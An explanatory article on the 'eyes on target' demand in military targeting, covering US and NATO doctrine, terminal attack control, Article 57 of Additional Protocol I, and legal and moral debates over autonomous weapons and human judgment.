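# The "eyes on target" requirement and human oversight of lethal military decisions

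## How an attack is decided and what "eyes on target" means

"Eyes on target" is an informal military expression for having someone able to see what a weapon is about to hit. In the debate over artificial intelligence in war, it has become shorthand for the demand that a human should observe the target, directly or through a live sensor, before anyone uses force against it. This demand has become more urgent as software takes over more of the work of finding and ranking targets. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

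"Eyes on target" has no legal definition. The phrase appears neither in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on how armed forces may attack, nor in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). American doctrine mentions "eyes on" in passing. According to *JP 3-09.3*, the US manual for close air support (air attacks on enemies near friendly troops), such support in stability operations often depends on factors including good intelligence and a controller with "eyes on" the intended target. This advice is specific to stability operations and is not a condition for attacks in general.

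An attack has many parts, so what people mean by "eyes on target" depends on which part they have in mind.

### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine on targeting, sets out six steps for attacking a target that turns up during operations, such as a lorry-mounted rocket launcher behind enemy lines. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

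To find targets, staff first decide which areas to search and which kinds of target matter most. Then, for example, an aircraft's targeting pod or a special forces team detects something under the trees near a road. Staff can discard this "emerging target", place it on the no-strike list, keep collecting information, pass it to planners who work on a slower schedule, or treat it as a potential target that needs quick action.

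To fix the target, operators point sensors at the object to get a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the launcher will stay within reach. Tracking then keeps it under observation. If the sensors lose the lorry in traffic, the operators usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again, since the vehicle that comes out of the far side of a village may be a different one.

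People make most of the decisions in the step known in doctrine as "target". Operations staff check that attacking the launcher fits the commander's objectives, and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) permit it. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, make sure friendly forces are clear, and present an option to someone with the authority to approve it. *JP 3-60* says these steps can take time.

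Engagement begins when the crew has received and understood the order. The crew and the controlling agency keep checking for changes that might affect the decision. Afterwards, someone confirms the impact, makes a first estimate of the damage, and may authorise another attack after a confirmed miss.

A human can step in at any of these points, but the chances of stopping the attack drop sharply once the weapon is released. Weapons in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds, and crews can steer only some of them, such as the Hellfire missile, away from the target in flight. *JP 3-09.3* treats this "post launch abort" as a last resort. The commander has to approve an alternative impact point beforehand, and the diverted weapon still has to land somewhere. With most weapons, then, a final check (in which a human looks at the target shortly before firing and can stop the attack)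 has to come before release to do much good.

Not all strikes run at this pace. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete every step by itself. In planned strikes, the decisions are spread out over time. A commander approves a bridge or a headquarters from a prepared list, and on the day the six steps confirm earlier decisions, or sometimes change or cancel them. Allies do not entirely agree on what this leaves for the crew to do. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP 3.9* (2016), Italy maintains that only "dynamic" targeting, the quick kind, always requires positive identification during the execution phase. On that view, a planned target may be identified before the mission begins.

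Three duties in the law of war apply throughout. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking what they are about to hit. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* treats distinction as a decision about the object of attack and proportionality as a decision about incidental deaths. An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal if the expected harm to nearby civilians is excessive.

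### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about the human role in attack decisions relies on the image of a loop, a decision cycle with or without a person inside it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds this image in a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a human approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself, but a human supervises it and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack.

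An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted when the current directive took effect, means the same and expressly includes weapons with a supervising operator, so a weapon can have a human on the loop and still be autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new edition had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

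There is little agreement beyond that. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan called it a critical gap that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted a report on its latest three years of sessions, but the dispute over how to characterise these weapons continued, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

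A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve. It doesn't fire anything, but it can shape a strike more than the weapon does. In the example above, a program might have picked the lorry out of a large set of images, labelled it a launcher and put it at the top of a list before any person had looked. An officer who then approves the strike is in the loop in the ordinary sense, but is choosing from the program's list.

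DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop thinking about human control in terms of loops, mainly because a person's position depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. A fighter pilot who "calls plays" for a formation of uncrewed aircraft is similarly hard to classify. Some would put that pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of it. DiNapoli also objects that the loop has no minimum standard for the quality of human involvement, so a person who approves a target in complete ignorance counts as much as one who has studied it for an hour.

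Both complaints are fair, but they may not justify dropping the terms. If the loop is defined as a single attack, the terms specify whether the weapon can fire without a person's approval, but not what that person knows.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, proposed a finer scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, give it in slightly modified form, from most human control to least:

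1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program puts forward several possible targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, and a human has to approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a supervising human can overrule it or abort.
5. A program selects and attacks in line with goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, and no human has any further part.

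Levels 1 to 3 of Sharkey's scale all put a human in the loop, so the scale separates cases that the older "loop" vocabulary lumps together. Picking one target out of several presumably takes more thought than approving or rejecting the only one on the screen. Level 4 puts a human on the loop, and level 5 takes the human out of it. Both the scale and the older terms classify attacks by who selects the target and who can stop the attack. Neither covers whether anyone sees the target, and a person at level 1 may be selecting a point on a map.

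### Four demands in one phrase

Somebody who insists on eyes on target may want any of four things.

In its plainest sense, "eyes on target" means that a human must perceive the target, by eye or through a live sensor, before the weapon reaches it. This requirement is weak on its own, because a person who sees a warm shape on a thermal camera has met it but may have no idea whether the shape is a fighter or a farmer.

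Identification is a further requirement, which means a human must determine what the target is and whether it belongs to a class that can lawfully be attacked. People can do this without perceiving the target directly. For example, analysts may establish from intercepted radio traffic that a building they have never seen houses a headquarters.

An attack also requires judgment, meaning a human's conclusion that it is justified in the circumstances. An officer may be certain that the lorry is a rocket launcher and still have to decide whether to strike while a bus is passing. *JP 3-09.3* gives air controllers five questions to answer before an attack, and only one concerns identification. The others are who and what else lies within the weapon's effects, whether a different weapon or method would spare them, how many civilians the attack would probably injure or kill, and whether that harm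 is excessive or calls for a decision at a higher level of command.

Last, the phrase can mean that a human authorises the attack shortly before the weapon fires, rather than the previous week. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) discusses a case that meets this requirement but none of the others. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person authorises every shot but has no meaningful control over the attacks.

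The phrase suggests one person doing all four things at once. Armed forces usually divide them, so that a sensor operator perceives the target, an analyst identifies it, a commander weighs the civilian harm and a pilot releases the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre consider this acceptable if people do not trust each other blindly and each answers for their own part. A critic could reply that warnings get lost in a divided process, because the person who notices a child on the screen may not be the person who weighed the civilian harm.

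It matters which demand is meant, because evidence against one may not weaken the others. If a test showed that software recognises tanks more reliably than soldiers do, that would weaken the case for human identification, but it would have no bearing on whether a human should judge the attack or who should answer for it.

### The military practices behind the phrase

Armed forces met these distinctions long before anyone worried about AI, and they have names for several of them.

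Positive identification is the military standard of "reasonable certainty" (the wording of *JP 3-09.3*) that an object or person is a lawful target. *JP 3-60* lists means of reaching that certainty, including visual recognition; electronic support systems, which pick up an enemy's emissions; friend-or-foe systems, which query another aircraft's transponder; and "non-cooperative" techniques, which recognise an object by its physical signature without any reply from it. The standard therefore need not rest on sight. *JP 3-09.3* names failure of positive identification as the primary cause of collateral damage. Critics of military AI can fairly cite that in support of careful identification, but it leaves open whether having a human look is the best way to identify a given target.

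Artillery crews seldom see what they hit. In observed fire, a forward observer watches where the first rounds land and radios corrections to the guns. *ATP 3.3.2.2* (2022), a NATO publication on air controllers, describes the observer as someone with the forward troops who is trained to call for and adjust supporting fire. The same entry adds that forward observers need separate certification to control air attacks. In unobserved fire, nobody watches where the rounds land, and the guns fire at coordinates taken from a map, an earlier photograph, or a radar that traced enemy shells back to their source.

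In air combat, visual identification is a stricter rule under which the pilot must recognise the other aircraft by eye before firing. American rules in the Vietnam War often required it to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft, so crews lost much of the advantage of radar-guided missiles that could reach well beyond eyesight. A rule like this can be policy rather than law. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), which US military lawyers use, explains that rules of engagement may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or limit escalation, which it treats as political purposes alongside legal and military ones. A government could adopt an eyes-on-target rule for one campaign and drop it for the next without any change in its legal obligations.

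The most developed practice is terminal attack control, in which a qualified controller, often on the ground with the troops, clears aircraft to release their weapons. *JP 3-09.3* distinguishes three types.

In Type 1, the controller sees both the target and the attacking aircraft, works out from the aircraft's path where the weapon will go, and clears each attack separately with the call "cleared hot". In Type 2, the controller still clears each attack separately but cannot see the aircraft at release, the target, or both. Night, bad weather and long-range release are typical reasons. A controller who cannot see the target needs accurate real-time data on it from another source. In Type 3, the controller gives a single clearance, "cleared to engage", for several attacks within set limits, such as a time window, a boundary on the ground or a specific set of targets, and can still abort. *Aviation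 Employment Considerations*, a United States Marine Corps student handout, states that Type 3 does not require the controller to see either the aircraft or the target.

*JP 3-09.3* warns against assigning a fixed level of risk to each of the three types of control. A satellite-guided bomb flies to its stored coordinates whatever path the aircraft took, so a controller cannot tell where it will fall by watching the aircraft. Accurate coordinates are therefore more useful than a direct view of the attack. The manual advises against Type 1 for such bombs and suggests that Type 2 with good digital targeting may reduce the risk more. The Marine Corps handout also distinguishes "bomb on target", where the aircrew must find the target or a mark for themselves, from "bomb on coordinate", where they do not need to see the target. Either method can be used with any type of control.

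Practice has moved far from the controller on a ridge with binoculars. Brady (2020) describes a strike based on a real one in the campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew found a column of vehicles 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops, and ground personnel hundreds of kilometres away used Type 2 control to direct the attack by satellite radio. Brady regards this as a poor use of close air support procedures. The case matters here because the aircrew who had found the convoy needed clearance from people far beyond sight of it.

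During the month of major combat in Iraq in 2003, aircraft on close support and related "kill box" missions struck 15,592 aim points, 79 per cent of the air attack effort. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* reports that much of this was Type 3, in which controllers cleared aircraft to drop within an area for a period of time. Some now propose similar advance limits for autonomous weapons, covering where, when and against what a weapon may act. The aircraft in Iraq, however, each had a crew who could still decline to drop.

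### Five weapons against the four demands

The table applies the demands to five ordinary ways of using force. "Authorises" means a human gives permission at about the time of firing.

| Case | Perceives | Identifies | Judges | Authorises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry rifle shot | Yes, by eye | Yes, sometimes wrongly | Yes, often in an instant | Yes |
| Artillery at a map position, no observer | No | Earlier, from intelligence | Yes, about the position | Yes |
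| Radar-guided missile beyond visual range | Only as a radar track | Yes, from electronic evidence | Yes | Yes, at launch |
| Drone watched by video | Yes, by live camera | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Sea mine | No | No individual ship | In advance, about an area and a kind of ship | No |

Most people probably picture an attack as a rifle shot. One soldier sees a man in a doorway, takes him for an enemy, decides to shoot and shoots. The soldier meets all four demands alone, though perhaps poorly. Horowitz and Scharre note that troops entering a room may have only fractions of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. An advocate of human judgment can admit this. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for keeping that judgment in an age of autonomous weapons, and opens with a 27-hour firefight that Ramos's Ranger platoon fought in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009.

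When artillery fires at a map position, nobody sees the target, but the attack more or less meets the other requirements. People identified an enemy battery at those coordinates, perhaps forty minutes earlier, judged the attack justified and gave the order to fire. On Sharkey's scale this is level 1, the highest degree of human control, which is awkward for critics who want perception in every attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on autonomous weapons, proposed as a minimum standard that whoever commands an attack should know the whole situation around the target and be able to respond if anything has changed since the planning. Horowitz and Scharre answered that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time awareness since the catapult.

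The long custom of firing at unseen targets is a strong objection to requiring perception in every attack. It is a weaker defence of any particular attack, because custom does not show that firing into a town without seeing the target is acceptable. A critic could also hold machines to a stricter rule than guns, on the ground that with a gun, a human at least chooses where the shell lands. The argument would then depend more on who selects the target than on whether anyone sees it.

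Whether a radar-guided missile meets the "eyes on target" requirement depends on what counts as perceiving the target. The pilot sees only a symbol on a display. Machines supply all the information behind the decision, as Horowitz and Scharre note, and after launch a computer guides the missile to the aircraft. Identification relies on friend-or-foe queries and signatures, which can mislead, since an aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile or may have a broken transponder. Still, a human weighs the evidence and decides to fire. A rule that required an image of the target would forbid these missiles, which air forces have carried for decades. Allowing them on the basis of a radar track means accepting that a machine may do the perceiving, as long as a person draws the conclusion.

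A drone crew watching live video can meet all four demands from another continent, so eyes on target does not require being physically close, at least while the video link holds. The crew may do better on judgment than the rifleman, since it can watch a house for hours without being shot at. But it sees only a narrow camera view from above, and the tasks may be split among several people in different buildings.

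A sea mine meets none of the demands when it explodes. People decide beforehand where to lay it, which type to use and when it becomes active. After that, it explodes when its sensors detect the conditions in its target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which a weapon will apply force. For a mine, these might be a certain magnetic field, engine noise or change in water pressure. If a ferry matches the profile, nobody is there to notice. The definition of an autonomous weapon, read broadly, covers the mine, which belongs at level 5 on Sharkey's scale. Nobody watches the target of unobserved artillery either, but the gunners have chosen a specific place and minute, and the shell arrives before much can change. The crew that lays a mine does not choose which ship it will strike or in which month.

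## The legal argument: does verifying a target require seeing it?

Critics who say that the law already requires eyes on target often rely on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty's provision on precautions in attack. In steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and must cancel an attack that proves unlawful.
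2. Verifying a target, and weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, takes evaluative judgment.
3. Only humans can make that judgment.
4. They must make it about this target at this time, and not just about a type of target.
5. So a human must observe the target before anyone fires.

A person could accept the first four steps and still reject the conclusion, because an officer with fresh radio intercepts can make a judgment about a particular target at a particular time without seeing it. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that nobody can judge a target properly without observing it. That assumption is the argument's weakest point, although lawyers have argued more about whether the judgment has to be human.

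### What Article 57 requires

Article 57(2)(a) imposes three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military ones, rather than civilians, civilian objects or things under special protection, and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking them. They must "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. They must also refrain from launching an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

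Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one", that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Neither passage mentions seeing or observing the target.

The Protocol binds only states that have joined it. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, and their armed forces include several of the most prominent in this debate. This matters less in practice than it might, because customary law binds every state, whether or not it has joined the Protocol. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats Article 57(2) as a statement of customary law, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) takes the same view of the duty to verify. Sari also cites a 2006 judgment in which Israel's Supreme Court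 required the army to have thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities.

Much depends on the word "feasible". Several governments have defined it, in declarations attached to the treaty, as practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Commanders may therefore consider the danger to their own troops of going closer, competing demands on scarce surveillance aircraft, and which weapons they have available. *Precautions in attack*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds the need to keep certain weapons for later attacks on targets that are more important or that put civilians at greater risk.

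The duty to verify requires attackers to do everything feasible to identify their targets correctly. A crew that does so and still mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher has not broken the rule. One early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly, but the negotiating conference rejected this as unrealistic.

Governments disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty tells attackers to seek more information if they have even slight doubt. Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and Norway's manual asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) objects to treating certainty as a single threshold. Sari agrees with them that the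 required certainty should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. On that view, a unit under rocket fire could act on weaker evidence than a unit that can choose when to bomb a warehouse.

### Who has to verify

During the negotiations in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states have since moved away from that reading, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. Sari reports that the British manual spreads responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Responsibility depends on whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. IIHL (2021), a paper published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, similarly places the duty on whoever has the authority and the practical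 capability. Sometimes that includes soldiers on the ground, who may have to check that they are attacking a military objective.

The person who fires therefore need not be the person who verifies the target. Jensen borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, in which an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb an enemy position hidden by bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance, and doesn't gather intelligence or do legal analysis. Jensen writes that attacks like this happen all the time.

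A critic can reply that sharing the duty doesn't reduce it. If planners verify a position in the morning and the pilot can't see it at noon, somebody still has to know whether the enemy has left since. The treaty's drafters recognized this problem. According to Sari, a commentary on the 1973 draft explained that those who launch an attack had separate obligations because earlier observations might prove partly wrong, or circumstances might have changed profoundly since the planning.

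### Whether the judgment has to be human

Sari divides verification into four tasks. For the lorry-mounted rocket launcher, staff gather information about the vehicle, assess how reliable the information is, decide whether the vehicle is legally a military objective, and confirm that the vehicle they are about to hit is the one they have been studying. Sari calls the last task "individuation".

Some targets take little evaluation to verify. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that in wars between regular armies, distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets often means recognising a tank or a fighter jet. Under the Protocol, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank will nearly always qualify, but a house takes more evaluation because it qualifies only in certain circumstances, such as when the enemy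 has put a headquarters in it. In wars against fighters without uniforms, Wood accepts that lookouts and people who phone in mortar coordinates can be hard to detect, and that attackers must treat people as civilians when in doubt.

Proportionality more clearly requires judgment, because applying it means weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. Sari reports near-universal agreement that this rule is among the hardest to apply and that current AI is not sophisticated enough to apply it. The claim that the law calls for evaluative judgment is therefore right about proportionality and some verification.

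The claim that only humans can supply this judgment is more controversial. It might mean that machines are not yet good enough, in which case better machines could make it false, or that the law reserves the judgment for people however good machines become.

Jensen goes through Article 57 clause by clause and concludes that it requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that human control can help to implement the law of war but should not be an end in itself. Jensen also argues that no prohibition exists because governments disagree. Greece and Germany have held that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while others have not. This argument is weaker than the textual one, because a lack of consensus may stop a new rule from forming but cannot establish which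 reading of an existing rule is correct.

Sari's analysis is more useful here because it separates the tasks. The duty to verify falls on people who plan or decide upon attacks, but Sari finds nothing in the text that limits the instruments they may use to meet it. One objection is that the treaty requires attackers to presume civilian status "in case of doubt", and that doubt is a human state of mind. Sari answers that a weapon satisfies the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and that whether someone has set the level properly is a question about the system's design. This answer deals well with uncertainty that the system registers, but not with cases where the system is confident and wrong.

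Amoroso and Tamburrini build their case for human control partly on such mistakes. They note that image-recognition systems in adversarial tests, in which researchers try to provoke errors, have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person would hardly make either mistake. Even if autonomous weapons come to match or beat soldiers on average, they argue, some disasters will remain that a human in the decision would have caught. They therefore doubt that an attacker who removes human judgment has taken all feasible precautions. (They also appeal to human dignity and to the need for someone to answer for war crimes.)

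Their remedy is a default rule that a human selects each target. Exceptions, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, would require international agreement. For strikes planned in advance, operators would only have to confirm that nothing has changed that affects the attack's lawfulness. They intend these rules for a new treaty, so they are partly proposing what the law should become. The rules also would not require eyes on target, because a human can select a target, or confirm that nothing has changed, without seeing it.

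Sari and the ICRC disagree more directly about existing law. According to Sari, the ICRC maintained in 2026 that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machines. Since no human intervenes after activation, the ICRC wants the user of an autonomous weapon to assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

Sari objects that this is impossible to do in full. The duty to verify concerns the specific object that the weapon will strike, and when the user activates a weapon that chooses its own target, there is no specific object yet. If humans had to complete every legal determination, all autonomous weapons would be unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not, so Sari thinks they should drop the categorical claim.

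The ICRC could reply that, for some weapons, humans make the legal determination and the machine only locates an instance of the target. Sari's own examples support this reply. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, circles a defined area looking for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, which people have decided in advance are lawful targets. When the weapon finds one, Sari writes, it directly applies the operators' legal decision and makes no separate judgment about the object's identity. The reply is harder to defend for a weapon that recognises several kinds of vehicle by learned visual features, because those features may be poor proxies for what makes a vehicle a lawful target.

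Even Sari thinks the law sometimes requires a person. If humans could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine could, doing "everything feasible" means involving them, other things being equal. The need for human judgment therefore depends on how people compare with machines in the given conditions. It may change as machines improve, or when pausing for human review would let the target escape.

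### This target, at this time

The critics have strong legal support for demanding a fresh judgment about a particular target. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still determine whether the shape under the trees is a launcher or a lorry, and Sari shows that manuals and courts consistently treat that question as the one that counts. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges required a case-by-case distinction and refused to decide whether attacks were lawful by looking at the character of the zones where they took place.

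A place on an approved list is not enough to verify a target either. Headquarters may approve a target from a file, days or weeks before the strike. The British manual requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists as circumstances change, for example when an enemy headquarters moves out of a building. Norway's manual comes close to an eyes-on-target rule for attacks on people, since attackers who lose sight of the person must identify him again. Sari considers verification complete only at positive identification, just before engagement.

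Pre-planned strikes remain lawful on this reading, but attackers need information that is current enough for the kind of target. A week-old photograph may still be good evidence of where a bridge is, while information about a lorry's location might be out of date within minutes.

Commentators also disagree about what counts as the target. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with mostly military personnel and five to ten civilian staff inside, and assumes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the law would require using the drone, since it does less harm. On this account the target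 is the command centre, and the drone only carries out a process that a human began.

This case is awkward for anyone who wants a human to observe each person before a weapon fires, because such a rule might leave the attacker with only the bomb. But Wood's legal argument has a weakness. If the duty to verify attaches to each person or object against which force is directed, as Sari maintains, then the cleaner with the broom is an objective rather than a bystander near one. An attacker who expects the drone to misidentify several people in one building would have trouble claiming to have done everything feasible to verify them. The lower death toll counts towards the duty to minimise harm, but meeting that duty does not remove the duty to verify.

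### From judging to seeing

The assumption that judgment depends on observation is hard to reconcile with how armed forces fight. If Article 57 required a human to observe every target, all unobserved artillery fire would be unlawful, but states do not treat it as unlawful. Their practice is good evidence of how they interpret the rule.

The drafting history also suggests that attackers can verify a target without seeing it themselves. The 1973 commentary listed land and air reconnaissance, by human or technical means, as ways to identify a target. A committee later reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. In its 2000 *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee accepted that crews flying above 15,000 feet might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. It still found nothing inherently unlawful about flying above the reach of air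 defences, and concluded that modern technology had allowed NATO to distinguish targets effectively in the vast majority of cases.

A sensor sometimes gives better evidence than seeing the target. A radar's emissions can reveal what kind of radar it is, while a person looking at a dish on a hill through a camera may have to guess. But sensors also have limits. Wood concedes that missiles which home in on radar emissions may strike civilian radar stations, and Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that an enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital. The emissions would still identify the radar correctly, but they wouldn't reveal the building next to it.

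Seeing a target helps verify some facts more than others. The law forbids attacks on people whom the attacker should recognise as wounded and out of the fight. Wood notes that infantry clearing a trench can often recognise such people, while the crew of a fast jet overhead usually can't. Wood holds each to a different standard, following a rule from a war crimes trial after the Second World War that courts should judge people on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

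On its own, this rule would give attackers an advantage for choosing weapons that show them less about the target. Article 57 partly prevents that by requiring feasible precautions in choosing the weapon as well as in checking the target. If a commander has a drone overhead whose camera could show whether a trench holds fighters or only wounded men, the commander needs a reason not to use it. So the law can require a human to look when looking is feasible and would improve the decision, but it doesn't require this for every attack.

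### A launcher beside a bus

Suppose at nine o'clock, analysts identify a vehicle as a rocket launcher, a legal adviser agrees it is a military objective, and a commander approves a strike. At ten, just before the aircraft releases its weapon, the launcher is parked beside a bus.

If a drone has watched the launcher throughout, the drone's crew knows that it is the same vehicle. Parking next to civilians hasn't made it a civilian object, but the expected harm has changed. Once the drone's crew can see the bus, those who can stop the attack must do so if the likely deaths would be excessive. That depends partly on whether the bus is empty or has forty people aboard, which the camera may not show. It also depends on what the launcher is doing. If the launcher's crew is asleep, the attackers lose little by waiting for the bus to leave, and the duty to minimise harm probably requires them to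 wait or to use a smaller weapon. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, a commander might lawfully strike at once, even expecting some passengers to die. A drone crew that notices the bus only after releasing the weapon must divert the weapon if it still can and the harm would be excessive.

Now suppose nobody has watched the launcher since nine. If another drone is ten minutes away and the launcher poses no immediate threat, a second look is feasible, and firing on the old information would probably breach the duty to verify, even if the bus had never arrived.

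If low cloud prevents another look, the attackers have to decide on the evidence they have. An hour-old sighting of a lorry is poor evidence of where it is now, so they would need more recent evidence, such as a radar track showing that rockets left that spot a minute ago. With that, they could lawfully fire at a launcher on an empty desert road without knowing about the bus, and its passengers might die without anyone having broken Article 57. Near a bus station at rush hour, they should expect buses even if they can't see any.

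An attacker who can see the bus might therefore have to hold fire when one who can't see it would be allowed to shoot. The duty to take feasible precautions reduces this difference but does not eliminate it. The difference is probably the best legal reason for a government to write an observation rule into its own orders, at least for vehicles that move among civilians.

An autonomous weapon might confirm from close range that the vehicle is a launcher, perhaps more reliably than an analyst watching from above, yet be unable to assess what a bus full of people means for the attack. Jensen sees no legal need for human judgment but still insists that such weapons be able to cancel or suspend an attack on new evidence, whether from outside or from their own sensors. This standard is stricter than the one the law sets for artillery, since a shell can't do either.

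Sari sees three ways for the attackers to meet their remaining duties once the weapon has found its target. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a human, which slows the attack. It can weigh the harm without a human, which current systems can't do well enough. Or its designers can program it to break off whenever it detects something nearby that might be civilian. That would spare the bus, but the weapon would also abandon many lawful attacks.

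## The moral argument: restraint, dignity and responsibility

Critics can accept that the law only sometimes requires someone to look at the target and still believe that killing someone unseen is wrong. They have three main moral arguments, which they often treat as one. The argument from restraint is that a human who sees the target may choose to spare it. The argument from dignity is that killing a person because of a sensor match treats that person as a data point. The argument from responsibility is that unless a human decides on each target, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the death. Some of these arguments support requiring a human to see the target, while others support requiring only that a human make a decision, and not all of them apply when the target is a missile or vehicle rather than a person.

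### Restraint

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts by soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. Robert Graves, on the Western Front, looked through a telescopic sight and saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, could have shot a man who was running half dressed along a parapet, holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot Fascists, but this man struck him as a fellow creature, and he held his fire. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had a clear shot at an Austrian lighting a cigarette but found he couldn't take it.

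Walzer calls these men "naked soldiers", though only the German in the bath was naked. All of them were lawful targets. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but not a soldier who is merely smoking a cigarette. Walzer does not claim that Orwell or Lussu had a duty to hold fire, but each had noticed something that made it hard to think of the man he saw as only an enemy.

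The argument that critics build on such cases goes roughly like this:

1. Soldiers may decline to kill a lawful target, and it is sometimes good that they do.
2. They usually do so because they notice something human about the person in front of them.
3. A machine that matches people to a target profile notices nothing of the kind, and neither does an officer who never sees them.
4. A war with fewer chances for mercy is morally worse.
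5. So a human should see a person before anyone kills that person.

The last step of the argument needs more support. If the bather has no right to mercy, an attacker who never sees him has not deprived him of anything he was owed. The lost chance of mercy is a drawback, but an attacker might accept it for the sake of something else, such as fewer civilian deaths.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer in Copenhagen, disputes the second step. He objects that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened or furious. Heller argues that nobody needs compassion to comply with the law of war, that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes, and that stress and anger do far more harm in combat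 than compassion does good. A soldier who lost a friend that morning might see the same man in the bath and shoot him out of revenge.

Walzer's own cases give Heller some support. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked German, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, saying the sergeant was the better shot, and the sergeant killed the man. Lussu also turned to the corporal beside him, but the corporal refused too. Walzer chose these cases because somebody had hesitated, so they are not evidence of how often soldiers show mercy. Orwell thought his own story proved very little, because such things happen all the time in wars.

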